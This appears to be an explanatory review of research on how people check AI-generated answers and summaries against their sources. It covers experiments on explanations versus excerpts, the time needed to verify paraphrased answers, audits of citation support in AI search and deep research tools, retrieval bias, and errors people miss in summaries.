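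The acceptance rates help to explain why accuracy fell. On simple answers, acceptance varied little between groups, and the only significant difference was that people with explanations accepted more than people with paragraphs (*d* = 0.51). On synthesized answers, the groups came apart:

| Acceptance of synthesized answers | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|
| Explanations above the full article | 1.46 |
| Explanations above paragraphs | 2.05 |
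| The full article above paragraphs | 0.57 |

All three differences were significant, and the first two were very large. Explanations and paragraphs both seem to have lowered accuracy, but people with explanations accepted errors, while people with paragraphs probably rejected correct answers.

Irons and colleagues offer a tentative reason for each. Checking a synthesized answer takes effort, so a person who has an explanation at hand may prefer to accept it. Three paragraphs may not contain everything a list or summary draws on, as earlier work on short excerpts had warned, and a person who can't find support for part of an answer may reject it. For instance, if the three paragraphs for the capercaillie's main finding left out either the artificial nests or the real hens, the correct answer would look partly made up.

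People's confidence fell on synthesized answers, which shows they noticed that these were harder. But the drop did not differ significantly between the groups, even though people with explanations missed the most errors.

### How far the results can be trusted

Irons and colleagues call the split by answer type exploratory, meaning it was added to the main analyses, and they call its findings preliminary. Data can be split in many ways, and some splits will show a pattern by chance. That is a modest worry here because the key result would stay below .05 even after a strict correction for a dozen possible splits. That result, that the effect of supporting information on accuracy depended on the type of answer, had a p-value of .004. The matching result for acceptance had an even lower p-value (p < .001).

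The small number of answers is a bigger problem. The experiment had 162 people but only 15 answers, six of them simple, from three articles of the same kind. The statistical tests show that other people would probably react to these 15 answers in much the same way, but not that people would react similarly to 15 other answers. One confusing list of threats, or one location that anybody could guess, might shift the comparison noticeably.

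The two types of answer also differed in length and subject. The simple answers were all short and about places or technology, while the synthesized ones were longer and about threats, findings and recommendations. Either difference could make an answer harder to check. A long answer has more claims to check, for example, even if they all come from one paragraph. To separate these causes, the experiment would have needed short synthesized answers, such as "climate change" as the main cause of a decline, and long answers copied from a single place. It had neither, so it shows that lists and summaries were harder to check than short facts, but not how much of that was due to synthesis.

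The invented errors may have made the task too easy. A person with the PDF could search for "Alberta" or for predator sightings and find nothing. Many real errors are harder to find because they wrongly combine true details from the source, as in the biography that merged two men called Dick Hanley. People might catch fewer of those, even with the whole article open.

An error rate of 30% is high but plausible. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes SCILIRE, a CSIRO tool that fills in tables from research papers. In four trials, working scientists changed between 7% and 35% of the AI's entries in the first round. That range includes 30%, though edits don't match errors exactly, because people miss some mistakes and reword some correct entries.

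How often the AI is wrong can change which kind of support looks best. Suppose people accepted right answers and caught wrong ones at the estimated rates, but only 7% of the answers were wrong. People with explanations would then be 94% accurate and people with the full article 90%, even though the explanation group would still miss 60% of the errors. Explanations would lead to higher accuracy whenever fewer than about 18% of the answers were wrong. So a company that tested its AI explanations on a fairly reliable system and measured only accuracy could conclude that they worked better than showing people the source.

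The participants had little at stake, and Irons and colleagues note that professionals who need good data might be less willing to accept an explanation. The scientists who used SCILIRE were unwilling to trust its output without checking it. They could also choose their evidence, because SCILIRE offers both the three best-matching paragraphs and AI explanations. Bölücü and colleagues observed that some users preferred to check the original PDFs, while others preferred the paragraphs. Participants in the experiment couldn't start with a paragraph and then open the article if the paragraph wasn't enough, as a sensible user often would.

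The prompt for the explanations is probably the most important limit on the main finding. A model told to justify an answer will often produce an argument for it, and other research suggests that people find such arguments persuasive. As Irons and colleagues point out, a prompt that asked for the case for and against each answer might have led to fewer missed errors. The prompt in SCILIRE is somewhat different, since it asks for the paragraph that shows the answer to be right rather than for an argument, but it also assumes that such support exists.

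### Related experiments

No one appears to have repeated the experiment yet. Two other works from 2026 test similar ideas in different settings and help show what the CSIRO results depend on.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that AI explanations helped people in an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. People who saw only the AI's answer recovered from 27.5% of its mistakes, compared with 47.5% for people who also saw an AI explanation. Agreement with the AI's correct answers also rose, from 62.5% to 89.2%.

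The two experiments compared explanations with different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Irons and colleagues. Without an explanation, the LSAT participants had only the AI's answer and their own reasoning, while the CSIRO participants had all or part of the source. An explanation may well be better than nothing but still much worse than the text it describes. The CSIRO experiment can't test whether an explanation is better than nothing, because every group had some supporting information. In both experiments, people with AI explanations missed more than half of the errors.

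*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment on fact-checking with an AI system that showed its evidence. Participants gave that evidence the most weight, with or without explanatory information. They found explanations useful for spotting where the AI might be less reliable, which is nearly the opposite of how explanations worked at CSIRO. The difference may be that these participants could compare an explanation with the evidence beside it. Irons and colleagues never gave anyone both, so their results don't show how many errors people would catch if they could read an explanation and then turn to the article.

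## How much longer does checking take when an answer departs from its sources' wording?

How fast people checked answers at CSIRO depended on what they checked them against, but an answer's wording also matters. A reader can match a copied sentence to its source almost at a glance, but has to think harder about one that rewords the source or combines it with others. In a 2024 experiment at Stanford University, Worledge and colleagues measured how much longer such sentences take to check.

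Search engines show pieces of web pages, while chatbots write their own answers. The researchers surveyed 200 people, and those who had used both tended to prefer search engines for high-stakes questions, partly because they offered a variety of sources and showed where an answer came from. These respondents liked chatbots for convenience and personalized answers. The experiment tested several kinds of answer that fall between search results and chatbot answers.

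### Five kinds of answer

Worledge and colleagues sorted answers by comparing each sentence (*u*) with the source quotes it cites (*Q*). *Q* ⇒ *u* means that the quotes imply the sentence, so anyone who accepts the quotes must also accept the sentence. *Q* ⇔ *u* means that each implies the other, so they carry the same information.

| Kind of answer | How a sentence relates to its cited quotes | In symbols |
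|---|---|---|
| Extracted | It is a passage copied from one source | *u* = *Q* |
| Quoted | It has the same information, in quotation marks, with a few linking words | *Q* ⇔ *u*, and *u* contains every quote |
| Paraphrased | It has the same information in other words | *Q* ⇔ *u* |
| Entailed | It follows from the quotes, but may omit details or draw a conclusion | *Q* ⇒ *u* |
| Abstractive | It may add claims that no quote supports | *Q* ⇒ only the cited part of *u* |

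One test question asked whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, come from the same country. The quoted answer consists of four quotes, which describe *La Vuelta* as an Argentine film by Enrique Dawi, Dawi as an Argentine director, *Joy Division* as a British-German-Hungarian film by Reg Traviss, and Traviss as a British director. A reader can infer from these quotes that the directors come from different countries, but the answer doesn't state this.

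The paraphrased answer doesn't draw it either. It should at least have kept all the information, but it mentions Dawi's contributions to "Argentine cinema" and Traviss's work in "the British film industry" without giving either man's nationality, which the question asked about.

The entailed answer is "No" followed by one sentence identifying Dawi as Argentine and Traviss as British. It omits the dates and job titles and adds a conclusion found in none of the quotes.

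An abstractive answer can add information that its quotes lack, which is sometimes useful. When someone asked who plays Jack's mother in the sitcom *30 Rock*, the quoted answer described the role without naming the actress. The abstractive version correctly named Elaine Stritch.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers used 480 questions of four kinds: real Google searches, similar searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that need facts from several Wikipedia passages, and medical questions from consumers.

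For each question, GPT-4 picked word-for-word quotes from relevant passages and joined them into a quoted answer. It then rewrote that answer into paraphrased, entailed and abstractive versions. Because all four answers started from the same quotes, comparing them is much fairer than comparing unrelated answers. The extracted answer was a list of the passages.

Two more systems brought the total to seven. In one, GPT-4 answered without sources and a Google tool looked for citations afterwards. The other was Google's Gemini app, with citations from its "Double-check response" feature.

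The researchers trained and tested 31 annotators recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Only 14 were still available to check the last two systems a month later. No annotator checked citations for two versions of the same answer, because knowing the sources would have made the second check faster.

The annotators rated how useful each answer seemed, from 1 to 3. This covered relevance, length and style but not correctness, which they often had no way to judge. They then assessed the citations:

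- *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support at least one claim in their sentence.
- *Citation coverage* is the share of sentences for which the cited sources together support every claim.
- *Time to verify* is how long a person takes to decide whether the cited sources cover a sentence.

Suppose a sentence makes three claims and has two citations, each supporting a different claim. Both citations are precise, but the sentence is not covered because the third claim has no support.

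To allow for slow and fast readers, Worledge and colleagues divided each checking time by the same person's average for quoted sentences. Someone who averages 20 seconds on quoted sentences and takes 30 on a paraphrased one would score 1.5.

### Rewording alone added over 40%

Sentences from paraphrased answers took over 40% longer to verify than sentences from quoted ones. The slowest were those from GPT-4 with citations added afterwards, which took about three times as long.

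| Kind of answer | Average words | Citations per cited sentence | Citation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 1.19 | 90% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 1.33 | 89% |
| Entailed | 33 | 1.90 | 85% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 1.75 | 76% |
| GPT-4, citations added afterwards | 34 | 3.14 | 43% |
| Gemini | 48 | 1.00 | 15% |

The first four coverage figures are calculated from the researchers' counts of sentences that failed.

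The 40% is striking because the paraphrased answers were about as long as the quoted ones and were meant to contain the same information. But the instructions told annotators to trust that every quotation was exact, so they only had to check that it wasn't taken out of context. That was safe here because software had matched each quotation to its source. People without that guarantee would have to compare the words themselves, so quotations would save them less time.

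More citations mean more sources to read, which probably explains part of the extra time but can't explain all of it. Paraphrased sentences had only 12% more citations than quoted ones. Gemini's sentences took longer to verify than those in any answer built from quotes, even though Gemini gave at most one citation per sentence.

A likely reason in Gemini's case is that many of its citations were poor matches. The researchers examined a sample of citations that supported nothing in their sentence. Among those from Gemini, three quarters shared keywords with the sentence but not its meaning. GPT-4's added citations often had the same fault. One answer about why people use plain English cited a page on how the International Organization for Standardization writes its documents. A reader has to study a page like that for a while to be sure it doesn't support the sentence.

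Poor citations slowed people down, but they weren't the main cause either. When Worledge and colleagues looked only at sentences with full citation coverage, checking still took longer as the answers moved further from quotation.

These times are for single sentences. Whole entailed and abstractive answers took about as long to verify as quoted ones, or longer, even though entailed answers are much shorter than quoted ones. The whole-answer results were noisier, however, and covered only answers with a citation for every sentence.

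### Why useful answers are slower to check

Perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200% between the extracted answers and the most abstractive ones, while citation coverage fell by about half. On a scale from 1 to 3, a 200% rise would mean the average went from the lowest possible score to the highest, so the researchers presumably rescaled the ratings, which makes the size of the change less clear than its direction.

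The complaints about quoted answers show where the gain came from. Of the quoted answers to medical questions that fell short of the top rating, 80% were too long. For questions that drew on several Wikipedia passages, 53% of the quoted answers below the top rating listed the facts without stating the conclusion. For the third-grader questions, 72% of them were in an unsuitable style, such as one that described a church's "bicameral" convention.

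Paraphrasing can fix an answer's style, but it can't shorten the answer much or draw a conclusion. For the medical and Wikipedia questions, paraphrased answers were about as useful as quoted ones, while entailed answers, which could leave out some information and combine the rest, were more useful. But doing so also removes wording that a reader could have matched to the source. A reader can check the quoted film answer by looking for four phrases, but to check the entailed one, they have to work out which facts the word "No" depends on and then find each of them.

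Much of this trade-off seems avoidable for coverage. Citation precision stayed between 95% and 100% in all the answers for which GPT-4 chose the quotes first, and even the entailed answers had 85% coverage. The steep drop occurred with the two systems that added some or all of their citations after writing.

Adding citations after an answer is written is hard because a claim may need several sources at once. If an answer names someone's maternal grandfather, one page may name the person's mother and another may name her father, but neither supports the claim alone. A tool that scores each page separately will find no good match. Testing every possible combination of ten candidate pages would mean checking 1,023 of them.

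More recent work also suggests that better citations need not make an answer less useful. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied AI-Q, an Nvidia system that ranked first among open-source deep research systems in May 2026. In AI-Q, the agent that writes the report normally works from other agents' notes. When the researchers gave it excerpts from the original sources instead, citation coverage rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, while the quality score barely changed, from 52.6 to 52.4. With only 50 questions, the gain in coverage could be due to chance.

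The extra time looks harder to avoid, since it appeared even when the citations were perfect. Better citations help readers find the evidence, but readers still have to understand both the evidence and the conclusion to compare them. Worledge and colleagues doubted that more capable models would make answers easier to verify.

The researchers recommend choosing the kind of answer to suit the task. Quotes work for a lawyer searching past cases, because the original wording matters. They don't work for a patient who needs medical records in plain language, where a mistake could be serious. For tasks like the patient's, the researchers found no kind of answer that was both useful enough and easy enough to check.

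### How good are the citations now?

Coverage was 15.0% for Gemini and 43.4% for GPT-4, both systems from 2024. Gemini's figure was low mainly because most of its sentences had no citation. Worledge and colleagues also mention a 2023 audit of AI search engines by Nelson Liu and colleagues, in which cited sources fully supported 51.5% of the sentences that needed a citation.

Audits from 2025 and 2026 give very different figures depending on what they count as support. Two of them tested AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results.

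For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected overviews for trending searches in March and April 2026 and split 7,491 of them into 98,020 claims. For 11.0% of the claims, they found no clear support on any page the overview cited. Most of these claims were missing from the pages, but some contradicted them. The true share may be lower, perhaps near 5%, because the researchers didn't read cited social media pages.

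Even so, only 41.9% of the overviews had support for every claim. The overviews averaged about 13 claims. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, about 78% of overviews of that length would contain at least one unsupported claim. The actual share was 58%, which suggests that unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same overviews.

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a similar contrast in a 2025 audit by Wu and colleagues. About 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support, but across seven models, between 50% and 90% of whole responses were not fully supported.

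In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues got a much worse result for AI Overviews on health questions in September 2026. They estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with citations. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

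By contrast, Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims. One likely reason is that they accepted support from any page cited in the overview, while Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages cited for each statement. A reader who opens only the page cited next to a statement won't find support that is on another page in the list. But the audits also differed in other ways. Agnoli and colleagues asked long, detailed questions, judged whole statements rather than small claims, and could score only about half of the statements.

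Several studies have also audited deep research reports. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial products in the summer of 2025. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports for *Cited but Not Verified*, and Hirsch and colleagues measured coverage for AI-Q and two other open-source systems.

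| Audit | Systems | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | OpenAI and Gemini deep research | Cited statements that match their source | 79% and 73% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Five deep research products | Citations that support their statement | About 40–80% |
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 commercial models | Citations that support their sentence | 39–77% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Three open-source systems | Citation coverage | 59%, 29% and 7% |

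Newer models have come out since these assessments. Nearly all of the assessments came from AI judges, which were imperfect. The one that Hirsch and colleagues used agreed with people on 76% of 50 sentences. *DeepTRACE* reports that 97.5% of the relevant statements from Perplexity's deep research mode had no support from any listed source. That is hard to reconcile with its finding that 58% of the same product's citations were accurate, so its most extreme figures deserve caution.

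The figures are also higher when an audit leaves out statements without citations. When those are counted, only about 55% of the statements in OpenAI's reports and 48% in Gemini's had a citation that supported them, according to the averages in *ReportBench*. Readers can't confirm the uncited statements from the report, although other AI models that searched the web judged 96% of OpenAI's and 92% of Gemini's to be true.

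Onweller and colleagues found that nearly all the links from the commercial models worked and that most led to a page on the right topic. The pages supported the specific facts much less often, especially when the models searched more. As tool uses rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Part of that drop may come from the scoring. The judge compared each sentence with one cited page at a time, so a sentence that correctly combined two pages could fail both comparisons. Models that search more probably write more such sentences.

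None of these audits timed people, so they can't show whether checking has become any faster since 2024.

### When a correct citation supports only part of a sentence

The entailed answer about the two films cites three of the four quotes, omitting the one that calls Dawi an Argentine director. A cited quote calls his film Argentine, but a foreigner can direct an Argentine film. Someone who opens all three citations will find the right films and names, and may not notice that the quotes never give Dawi's nationality. Unless the surrounding text gives it, the sentence isn't covered, even though every citation is precise.

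Worledge and colleagues found that partial support of this kind became more common as answers moved away from quotation. It affected about 2.5% of sentences in quoted answers, 7% in paraphrased, 10% in entailed and 12% in abstractive ones. Quoted answers that lacked coverage usually did so because a sentence had no citation, which a reader can see immediately. To discover partial support, they have to read every cited source and track which claims remain unsupported.

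*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three models on biomedical research questions. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, 37.4% supported the claim beside them, 46.7% supported it partly, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper.

One cause is that a model may cite a page that it did not take the statement from. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes work by van Dort and Heuss (2026), who looked inside an AI system that answers from retrieved passages. They found that the decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

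Citations can also get lost when an agent writes a sentence from several cited notes but keeps only some of the citations, an error Hirsch and colleagues call "insufficient citations." They also counted errors of every kind, including invented content, at each stage of the three systems. Agents that summarized one document at a time made errors in 1% to 15% of the sentences sampled. In AI-Q, the agent that summarized all the documents from a search together made errors in 62%. The agents ran on different models, which may account for some of the difference.

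## When is a short excerpt enough, and when does it mislead?

A citation leads readers to a page, but they still have to find the relevant part, so many tools show a short excerpt. Butcher, Zilka and colleagues (2023), in *Optimising Human-Machine Collaboration for Efficient High-Precision Information Extraction from Text Documents*, used excerpts to collect facts about murder trials in the United Kingdom. Nearly all the answers they confirmed this way were right, but they missed many facts.

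### Facts from murder trials

People who study bias in the courts need tables of facts about many cases, such as the victim's sex, the defendant's earlier convictions and whether the murder was premeditated. Judges often mention these facts when they explain a sentence. The 20 sets of sentencing remarks in this test ran from 500 to 14,000 words.

Butcher and colleagues wrote a program called ELICIT (not the research tool Elicit) that searches each document with five methods. One looks for keywords, and another has a language model answer a question such as "What sex was the victim?" Each method suggests an answer and shows the snippet behind it. The user chooses the right answer and can open a window with more of the surrounding text.

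When ELICIT showed one suggestion per method, the user spent an average of 102 seconds on a document, and long documents took no longer than short ones. Working by hand took longer as documents grew, and ELICIT was about ten times as fast for documents of 4,000 words or more.

The user made only five mistakes in 260 decisions. This success depended on both the snippets and the user's ability to judge which suggestions made sense. When software chose among the same suggestions without a person, fewer than half of its answers were right for four of the 13 kinds of fact.

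However, the conditions were very favorable. Because the material was distressing, the researchers used only themselves and their collaborators. One of the researchers checked the trials with ELICIT and had also collected facts from some cases by hand. That researcher knew exactly what each question meant and may already have read some of the remarks in full. Other people would probably make more mistakes.

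### What the snippets left out

The five mistakes don't include facts that ELICIT never showed. These lower *recall*, the share of the facts in the documents that end up in the table. Average recall was only 0.56 with one suggestion per method, but rose to 0.78 with three. This halved the share of missing facts, from 44% to 22%, but the average time slightly more than doubled, to 227 seconds.

A user can't see which facts are missing. If ELICIT shows nothing about earlier convictions, the judge may not have mentioned any, or the search may have missed the passage. To find out, the user would have to read the whole document, which is the work ELICIT was supposed to save.

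Butcher and colleagues blame the five mistakes on contradictions within the snippets. In one snippet, the judge could not find "a lack of premeditation such as to amount to a mitigating factor." The user recorded that the murder was not premeditated. Later in the text, the judge repeated this remark, but first found that there had not been "a significant degree of planning or premeditation as an aggravating factor."

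The judge applied two tests. A lot of planning would have counted against the defendant, and a lack of it would have counted in their favor. This murder fell in between, so neither "premeditated" nor "not premeditated" describes the ruling well. The snippet contained only the second test. Even by itself, it doesn't support the user's answer, because the judge declined to find a lack of premeditation. But the phrase "lack of premeditation" stands out, and a reader can easily overlook the "cannot find" before it. Someone who read the full ruling would have been much less likely to make this mistake.

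### How much of the text does a claim need?

A judge can state a victim's sex in one sentence, but the evidence for a claim about a novel may be spread over hundreds of pages. Karpinska and colleagues' NoCha test has 1,001 pairs of true and false claims about 67 books, nearly all of them recent novels. They measured how much of the book was needed to check some of the pairs, and nearly half of those required all of it.

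In the mystery novel *How to Solve Your Own Murder*, Emily Sparrow was pregnant with John's child and disappeared in 1966. The chapters set in 1966 leave two possible fathers. Much later, in the present day, John tells a woman named Annie that he is her grandfather, which settles the question only for a reader who knows that Annie's mother was Emily's baby. An excerpt from 1966 would make the claim that John was the father look doubtful, and the later scene alone would seem unrelated to Emily.

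People who had read the books found such claims easy to judge. The researchers asked one new reader for each of six books to judge claims about it, and these readers agreed with the original labels on 148 of the 152 claims. The claims averaged 18 words, but the books averaged about 98,600, which would take about six and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. Checking these claims is therefore hard mostly because it requires reading the book, which someone checking an AI's summary hopes to avoid.

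Some claims are hard to check even for people who have read the source. For *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025), language models invented backstories for characters in well-known novels, and people judged whether each backstory fitted the book. Only 94 of the 795 backstories clashed with a single detail. The other 88% required evidence from several places, and a backstory could be wrong because it made a character's later behavior implausible. Three people who knew the books judged 100 of the backstories and got 82% right. When they disagreed, it was often because someone was tired or forgot something and so overlooked information. Labeling one backstory took about ten minutes, even for people who had read the book several times.

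### What models could do with excerpts

Karpinska and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, could judge the claims from excerpts. They selected excerpts of about 285 words each using BM25, the word-matching method that CSIRO used. A model got credit for a pair only if it judged both claims correctly, so guessing would score 25%.

| What GPT-4o read | Pairs right | True claims accepted | False claims rejected |
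|---|---|---|---|
| 5 excerpts | 28.9% | 33.7% | 90.0% |
| 25 excerpts | 46.5% | 57.5% | 81.7% |
| 50 excerpts | 51.0% | 65.7% | 79.6% |
| Whole book | 58.2% | 77.5% | 75.9% |

The first column covers about 350 pairs that all the commercial models attempted. The other two columns cover every pair GPT-4o attempted. It attempted 1,001 pairs with excerpts but 617 with the whole book, because some books were too long for it.

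With five excerpts, GPT-4o did little better than guessing, mainly because it rejected many true claims. Half of the claims were true, but it accepted only about 22% of all claims. More excerpts helped it find the missing support. People at CSIRO who saw three paragraphs also rejected more correct answers than those who saw the full article, though the effect was much smaller.

Accuracy also varied with how much of the book a pair required. Given 50 excerpts, which together averaged 17% of a book, GPT-4o got 73% of the pairs that needed a sentence or two right, 46% of those that needed a passage, and 41% of those that needed the whole book. The 73% figure is rough because that group had only 15 pairs.

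A model can do better with the right excerpt than with the whole text. When Karpinska and colleagues asked models about short stories, several did worse with the complete collection than with just the relevant story, Claude 3 Opus by as much as 44.5 percentage points. *Narrative World Model* (2026) reports a similar result for long serial fiction, where a model did much better with only the relevant chapters than with every earlier chapter. But the researchers in both experiments already knew where the evidence was, and a person checking an answer usually doesn't.

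Models have improved since then. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o1-preview led the NoCha ranking with 67.4% by February 2025. Today's models are much stronger. In August 2025, Yu, Chung and colleagues wrote that models had "largely conquered" the public part of the test, but that part consists of classic novels, which models may know from their training. GPT-4o judged 80.2% of a sample of claims about these novels correctly without seeing any text, compared with 73.8% when it had 20 excerpts and 57.4% when it had only the best one. Guessing would score 50% here because each claim counted separately.

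A result in *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (November 2026) suggests that a few passages are often still not enough. A Claude model used eight retrieved passages to answer multiple-choice questions about 60 long novels and got 56.8% right. A more elaborate search did no better, at 55.7%. The experiment did not test the same model with the whole books, so some of the errors may not be due to the excerpts.

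### Why a search tends to find agreement

A tool that looks for evidence about an answer often uses the answer as the search query. The ranking method BM25 favors passages that share the answer's words. Many newer systems turn each text into a *vector*, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare two vectors by the angle between them. A smaller angle means a higher *cosine similarity*. Both methods measure resemblance, and a passage can resemble an answer without supporting it.

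*MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a town had 1,200 residents in 2010. One sentence gives the same number in different words, and another says 1,400. Both closely resemble the claim, but only the second would warn a reader that the claim might be wrong.

Researchers tested similarity search on pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit that changed a fact. They reworded one sentence in each pair by translating it into German and back, then used the result as the query. Cosine similarity ranked the contradicting sentence above the agreeing one in only 1.2% of 3,932 searches.

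*SparseCL* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains that similarity carries over from one text to another. If the vector for "1,400 residents" is 10 degrees from the claim and 10 degrees from a paraphrase of the claim, then the claim and its paraphrase can be at most 20 degrees apart. A search that places contradictions near a claim must therefore place the claim's paraphrases fairly near as well, so it can't separate the two by similarity alone.

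The 1.2% figure overstates the danger for a tool that shows several excerpts. Because the query reworded the agreeing sentence, that sentence was almost certain to rank first. The contradicting sentence was nearly identical, so it probably ranked just below it, and a reader who saw both would notice the conflict. The risk is greater if a tool shows only one excerpt, or if a text repeats a claim many times and corrects it once.

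Xu, Lin and colleagues built a method that searches for contradictions directly, by looking for passages that match a claim in most respects but differ sharply in a few. On contradictions written by GPT-4, it raised a ranking score from about 0.6 to over 0.9, where 1 is perfect. But Banerjee and Usbeck found that 63% of the gain on one of these tests remained when they hid the claim from the part of the method that looks for contradictions. GPT-4's contradictions had a recognizable style, so the method could often pick them out without comparing them with anything. Banerjee and Usbeck's own method had the same weakness, but on the Wikipedia sentences, where style doesn't help, it ranked the contradiction first three times as often as the older method did.

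Retrieval models can also score a passage higher because it contains the answer they already associate with the question, since they are built from language models and retain some of those models' knowledge. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) gave eight retrieval models pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer to a question. The more strongly a model associated an answer with the question, the higher it scored the sentence containing that answer, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.52. The link was weaker but still present when the sentence containing that answer was about something else and the other sentence addressed the question.

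The sentences were short and artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often this bias hides evidence in real documents. If it works the same way there, it could be a particular problem for lists. A search for threats to the capercaillie would favor passages about well-known threats, but a threat the AI left out may well be less familiar. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that retrieval models also tend to rank short passages and literal matches higher, sometimes above a passage that contains the answer.

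A wrong answer can also make it harder to find the evidence against it. *Robust Information Retrieval for False Claims with Distracting Entities* (2021) describes an older retrieval model that made more mistakes when looking for evidence against false claims than for evidence supporting true ones. One reason was that the false claims more often named irrelevant people, places or things. For example, if an AI wrongly places the capercaillie study in Alberta, a search for "Alberta" may miss the sentence about Scotland because that sentence matches none of the important search words.

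When a fact-checking system has to find its own evidence, its accuracy falls more on false claims than on true ones. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a system given evidence chosen by people correctly judged 42 of 66 false claims and 17 of 21 true ones. When it had to search a full collection, it correctly judged only 20 of the false claims and 14 of the true ones. There were few true claims, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

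### When there is no contradiction to find

Even a perfect search would sometimes find no evidence against a false claim. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, studied how the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 75 claims. The fact-checkers relied on evidence that ruled out the claim by itself in only 20 cases. In 49, they had to know what the claim was based on to show that it rested on a misreading of its source or a false assumption, or came from somewhere unreliable, such as a satirical article. In five others, they found no trustworthy evidence for the claim.

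One false claim was that half a million sharks could die to make COVID-19 vaccines. Probably no one had written beforehand that the vaccines would not kill sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by showing that it was based on the false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, which is harvested from sharks.

Someone who checks an AI answer against its source has one advantage over these fact-checkers: they already know which text the answer should be based on. They can reject a claim that the text doesn't support, even if nothing contradicts it. But an excerpt can't show that the rest of the text lacks support for the claim. For example, three paragraphs from the capercaillie article can't show that the whole article contains no count of predator sightings.

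### Which claims can an excerpt settle?

A useful test is to ask whether anything else in the text could change the verdict. If not, the excerpt is enough.

A short excerpt is enough to check the location of the capercaillie study, and most names and dates. It is enough for a number if it also shows what the number measures. For the fall from 53% to 22%, the excerpt would need to show that the nests were artificial and that the figures cover only pine martens. For a judge's ruling, it would need to include the whole ruling, with any conditions or exceptions.

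The reader also needs to know who is speaking and why. When GPT-4o judged one NoCha claim about a thriller, it cited a passage in which a character was clearly lying. An excerpt from a research article could mislead in the same way if it contained a theory that the authors later rejected.

A short excerpt usually can't confirm a true claim about "all," "none" or "only," and it can make a false one look true. One false claim in NoCha was that none of the writers on a train had joined an excursion, because they had to stay for a festival event. Claude 3 Opus accepted the claim, citing a passage about chairs set out for the people at the festival. The passage was real and seemed to fit, but a passage about the people who stayed behind can't show that no writer went on the excursion, and one passenger who went was also a writer.

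A short excerpt is also not enough to confirm that a list is complete. It usually can't confirm that a finding or cause is the main one either, unless it shows that the authors consider it the most important.

An excerpt that neither supports nor contradicts an answer isn't enough reason to reject the answer. The reader can read more of the text or search again in different words, including words that would appear if the answer were wrong. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) follows one false claim through four versions of a search, some of them slanted for or against it. The top three results were almost the same each time, and most of the differences came further down the list. This is only one example, but it suggests that it helps to look beyond the first few results.

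## How well do people find errors in summaries?

A reader who sees only an excerpt of the source may miss an error in a summary because the evidence is elsewhere in the text. In studies of summaries, people can usually read the whole source, and they still miss many errors. How many they miss depends partly on whether researchers ask them to judge the summary as a whole, judge each sentence or clause, or mark the exact words that are wrong.

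Researchers who have people judge long summaries most often ask for a single verdict on the whole summary. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on long summaries. In 44 of them, people had judged such summaries, and 37 of those papers used verdicts on the whole summary. Only six used verdicts on smaller pieces.

### Averaging bias

Anyone giving a summary a single verdict is supposed to call it unfaithful if even one sentence is unsupported. If each supported sentence scores 1 and each unsupported sentence scores 0, the summary's score is its lowest sentence score. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of a three-sentence summary with one error. The lowest score is 0, so the summary is unfaithful. But the mean is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67, and people often accept a summary like this because most of it is right.

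To test how common this is, Zhang and colleagues took four collections of summaries that people had already judged as a whole. They had five AI models score every sentence, then compared people's verdicts with each summary's lowest and mean sentence scores. The mean matched people's verdicts better than the lowest score did for all five AI judges on two of the collections, and for three of the five on the other two.

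| Collection | Match with lowest score | Match with mean score | Accepted summaries that all five AI judges faulted | Flagged sentences confirmed as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The matches are correlations for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the five judges. The last two columns come from a check of summaries that people had accepted but every AI judge had faulted. An annotator reread up to 25 of these per collection and compared the flagged sentences with the source. In total, 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were wrong, though some of the errors, especially in HaluEval, were stray website text in the summaries.

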